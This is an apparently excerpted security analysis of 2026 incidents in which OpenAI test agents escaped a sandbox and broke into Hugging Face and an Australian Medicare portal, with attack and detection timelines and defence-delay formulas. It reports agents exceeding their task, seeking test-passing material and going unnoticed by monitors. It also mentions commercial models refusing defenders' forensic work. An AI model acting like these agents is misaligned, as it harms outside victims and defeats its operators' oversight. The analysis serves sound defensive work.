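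The draft also protects AI research that would help an adversary build comparable models, but a cap doesn't keep that research from leaking. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study published in July, examines how to protect the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Someone can pass on some of these insights in a few lines of code or a brief conversation, or reveal them by leaving a screen in view. A page of notes of about three kilobytes would pass through the 32-kilobit cap in less than a second, and an employee who remembers the notes can share them without using the network.

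The loss from a stolen algorithm can be large. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who learned a method that halved it again would gain as much as by doubling their supply of chips.

Delay can't be compared with detection plus response when there is no delay and often no trace to detect. The owner can instead reduce how many people know the whole of an insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this compartmentalization the main principle of their five insight security levels. If each person who knows a secret has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it away in a year, the chance of a leak within the year is 39 percent when 500 people know it and 2 percent when 20 do.

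A company can choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks adversaries are more likely to target the weights. But protecting insights also requires adequate weight security, since anyone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

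The higher insight levels would restrict researchers' travel, remote work and communication. According to the study, these restrictions would probably hurt productivity more than protecting weights does, because weights can stay in one building while researchers go home every evening.

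## The AI agent intrusions of 2026: times when the attacker is a machine

The draft Security Level 5 standard considers an attacker with the resources of a thousand people, but no person directed the best-documented break-ins of 2026. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions, broke into other organisations' systems while OpenAI was testing the agents. OpenAI had not told them to do this and did not know about it for some time.

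Two of these cases have enough dated records for a timeline. Each has two defenders: the victim, whose system the agent enters, and the operator, the company that runs the agent. They notice the attack at different times, and either may end it. The analyst therefore needs to time the victim's detection, the operator's detection, and containment separately.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which they thought might hold material that would help them pass. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,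 counted roughly 1,200 agents that had been in contact with one another, of which about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt proposed the bandwidth cap.

| Date | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Responders trace an alert to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| 5 July | | A second alert shows that agents have taken over an internal server; OpenAI takes it offline |
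| 7 July | | Cyber tests resume |
| 8–9 July | | Agents reach the internet |
| 11 July | Agents break into production systems | |
| 13 July | Staff cut off the agents' access | |
| 16 July | Discloses the attack, attacker unknown | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | | A third alert, about agents inside OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | Confirms that the evidence matches | Links its agents to the attack and stops the tests |
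| 21 July | | Discloses its role |

The time a victim has to detect and respond depends on where the attack starts. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. For the first two days, the agents worked mostly from other companies' systems, where Hugging Face had no sensors. They began breaking into Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July and had full control of a production machine by 19:53 UTC that day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. They were therefore inside for between 42 and 62 hours before the last recorded action.

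OpenAI found that the AI agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters. To prevent this, defenders would have had to detect the attack within that time, even if they could respond instantly.

The split of the 42 to 62 hours between detection and response is partly a guess, because Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives no time for the first alert. The disclosure, published on a Thursday, says that staff detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday 13 July. If so, nearly all of the exposure was detection time, most of it on a weekend. Several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody gave them a high enough priority or connected them. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages a responder within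 minutes on any day.

OpenAI, which operated the agents, took longer to connect them to the attack. It did so nine days after the break-in and seven days after Hugging Face had shut them out. The discovery was partly accidental, because the alert of 19 July concerned a different set of actions inside OpenAI. While investigating that alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. These dates come from OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine how it ran its investigation. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) provides some outside support, citing a Reuters report that staff began to see signs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July.

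OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene on 27 June. Its responders knew which test had caused the alert, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. The responders identified the source correctly but underestimated what it could do, whereas the guards at Y-12 misjudged who was making the noise. If OpenAI had stopped the test that day, the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later might never have happened. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

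The two defenders also achieved containment at different times. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, but that may not fully explain why the attack ended. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had already stopped early on 12 July, but could not explain why. The number of recorded actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 the next day and 1,130 on the last day. Attributing the whole decline to the defenders would overrate their response.

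Hugging Face could only lock the agents out of its own systems. Agents were still breaking into OpenAI's systems on 19 July. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and all training and use of the main model on 25 July. It found and shut down one more related version on 29 July. Stopping an AI attacker, unlike arresting a burglar, can require finding other copies of it.

### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

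In June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal test. It tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. After the site blocked some of its requests, the agent broke in and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent read patient records.

The break-in happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November.

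| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI had a record of it (12 August at the latest) | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency (10 September) | 29 days |
| From the email until someone at the agency read it | 35½ hours |
| From then until the agency took the portal offline (15 September) | 4 days 4 hours |

The total is about 88.5 days, against a delay of roughly an hour. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the wait for the email as 84 days instead of the 83 in the table, apparently because it counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.

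Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, never detected the attack. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an investigation would examine why government systems had not detected it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

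A database of incidents might still record a discovery time of 84 days, from the break-in until the agency read the email. That figure would reflect how long OpenAI's review and correspondence took, not how well the agency's sensors worked. Some of the discovery times behind the 198-day average that Farhang and Grossklags calculated may have similar origins.

OpenAI found the break-in because it had begun searching its past test runs after the Hugging Face attack. By 12 August, it had been searching for at most 23 days. The break-in went undetected in the earlier weeks because nobody was looking. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company told Australia it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI should have informed the victims much sooner, even with partial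 information.

The email went to a public address for security tips, which staff checked once a day. The agency then spent a weekend and two working days confirming the flaw before it closed the portal. A company that runs agents could reach likely victims faster by agreeing on a telephone number with them in advance, though it can't know who all of them will be. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations.

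The agent had finished in June, so closing the portal did not interrupt it. OpenAI reported no sign of continuing access in its email. The four days of response measure how long the flaw stayed open to anyone else after the agency learned of it.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Under 13 hours, to wide administrative access | About an hour |
| Victim's own detection | Probably about two days | None |
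| Operator's detection | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
| Victim closes the way in | 42 to 62 hours after the break-in | 88 days after the break-in |

In both cases the attack was over before the operator knew about it. The owner of a cluster that holds model weights would be both operator and victim, so an operator's record on its own systems is more relevant. OpenAI's report gives two examples. When agents broke further into its research systems on 19 July, an alert came the same day and responders were removing the agents' accounts in the first hours of 20 July, a combined detection and response time of about a day. But agents had been tampering with an internal server since 9 July, unnoticed for ten days. An examiner who had measured only the first case would have certified a time of about a day, although the same staff took over a week longer to detect the other.

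### Delays measured with people

Most figures for delay come from people, such as engineers who attack safes with drills and soldiers who run at fences. For networks, the UK AI Security Institute has built a simulated attack of 32 steps that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, or about 37 minutes a step. At Hugging Face, the agents together performed an action every 22 seconds on average, and every 11 seconds on the busiest day. At the average rate, they would perform about 100 actions in 37 minutes. This doesn't mean they were 100 times as fast as a person, because an action is much smaller than a step and most of the 17,600 actions failed. Their actual speed advantage is unknown because there is no human team's time for the same break-in.

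An analyst can still calculate how much of an advantage a defence would survive. Suppose the delay P comes from human testers and a machine works k times as fast. If the defender finds intruders by searching the logs at set times, the machine's speed doesn't change D, and the defence holds only while:

P / k > D + R, or k < P / (D + R)

If the intruder's own actions set off the alarm, a faster intruder also triggers it sooner. Detection time then shrinks with the delay, and only the response time stays the same:

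P / k > D / k + R, or k < (P − D) / R

With the institute's 20 hours as P and invented values of 8 hours for D and 4 hours for R, the two kinds of detection give these results:

| Attacker's speed | Detection by scheduled search | Detection by the attacker's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 8 h to spare | 8 h to spare |
| Twice as fast | 2 h late | 2 h to spare |
| Three times as fast | 5 h 20 min late | No margin |
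| Five times as fast | 8 h late | 1 h 36 min late |

A defence whose delay comfortably exceeds detection plus response against people can fail against a machine that is only twice as fast. Delays that don't depend on the attacker's skill, such as a compulsory waiting period or a bandwidth cap, last just as long however fast the attacker works, but they help only with some targets. A bandwidth cap, for example, does little to protect small files. The largest private file that OpenAI says its agents downloaded was 731 megabytes, which would pass through a 200-megabit-per-second cap in about half a minute.

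The AI agent's speed may have decided the outcome at Hugging Face, where staff would have cut off access before a human team that needed three days for the same work could finish. Speed made no difference at the Medicare portal, because the agency would not have noticed a slower intruder either.

Delay also depends on the number of agents attacking. If one agent has a 1 percent chance of getting past an obstacle, 700 agents working independently have a 99.9 percent chance that at least one of them will. A delay measured with a single tester is then much too long, because the barrier holds only until the first agent gets through. The agents at Hugging Face shared what they learned rather than working independently, which probably helped them. Wijk and colleagues found that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone. But more agents can't shorten a fixed wait, such as the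 time until a scheduled job runs.

The institute's 20 hours is an estimate of human effort and should not be used directly in the inequality as a real network's delay. The builders of a simulated network also put a way through it, whereas a real network may have several or none that the attacker can find. Unless the exercise includes staff who can detect and remove an intruder, it measures only P. An attacker who loses nothing by setting off alarms can take the fastest route, however noisy, but a real intruder might have to choose a slower one.

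### Faster defenders

Defenders can use the same kind of software. Hugging Face first noticed the attack through a system that uses a language model to separate security signals from everyday noise. It then had AI agents go through a log of more than 17,000 events. It says this took hours and estimates that people would usually need days, but its disclosure doesn't describe a timed trial. The agents' work served mainly to reconstruct the attack, so it would shorten R only where defenders can't act until they understand what happened. Microsoft was in that position in 2023, when it spent a week on the wrong explanation for the forged tokens.

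Hugging Face's analysis was also delayed because the commercial models it tried first refused much of the work. Their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out, so staff switched to a model they could run themselves. On the website of SANS, a security training organisation, Rob T. Lee, co-author of a post-mortem for security chiefs, advises defenders to test such a model before they need one.

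He also recommends planting fake credentials and fake systems, since agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. This looks like one of the cheaper ways to detect intruders sooner. The early probes at Hugging Face were each too minor to trigger an alarm, but nobody has an honest reason to use a fake password, so a single attempt is enough to trigger one. Fakes also slow the agents down.

In the example with 20 hours of delay, an automatic response that takes 15 minutes instead of four hours would let the defence withstand an attacker 48 times as fast as a person, if the attacker's actions set off the alarm. If detection depends on staff searching the logs at set times, the same change only raises the limit from 1.7 to 2.4 times a person's speed. Automating the response therefore helps little until detection is automatic too.

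Searching old records takes a lot of computing. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day, on about 7,000 chips, to review around 50 petabytes of data for incidents. OpenAI also said in its incident report that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. A timeline analysis would also require knowing when they would have done so and how staff would have responded.

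The alert of 27 June shows why the last point matters. A monitoring tool had worked and people had found the cause, but on-call staff had to decide whether to stop the test, with no experience of the risk. With Schwartau's reaction matrix, OpenAI would have made that decision beforehand. For tests like this, the matrix could include a rule that an unexplained network scan pauses the run until a named person restarts it. Frequent false alarms would waste some of OpenAI's computing time and annoy its researchers, but pausing a test, unlike pausing a public service, would not keep customers waiting.
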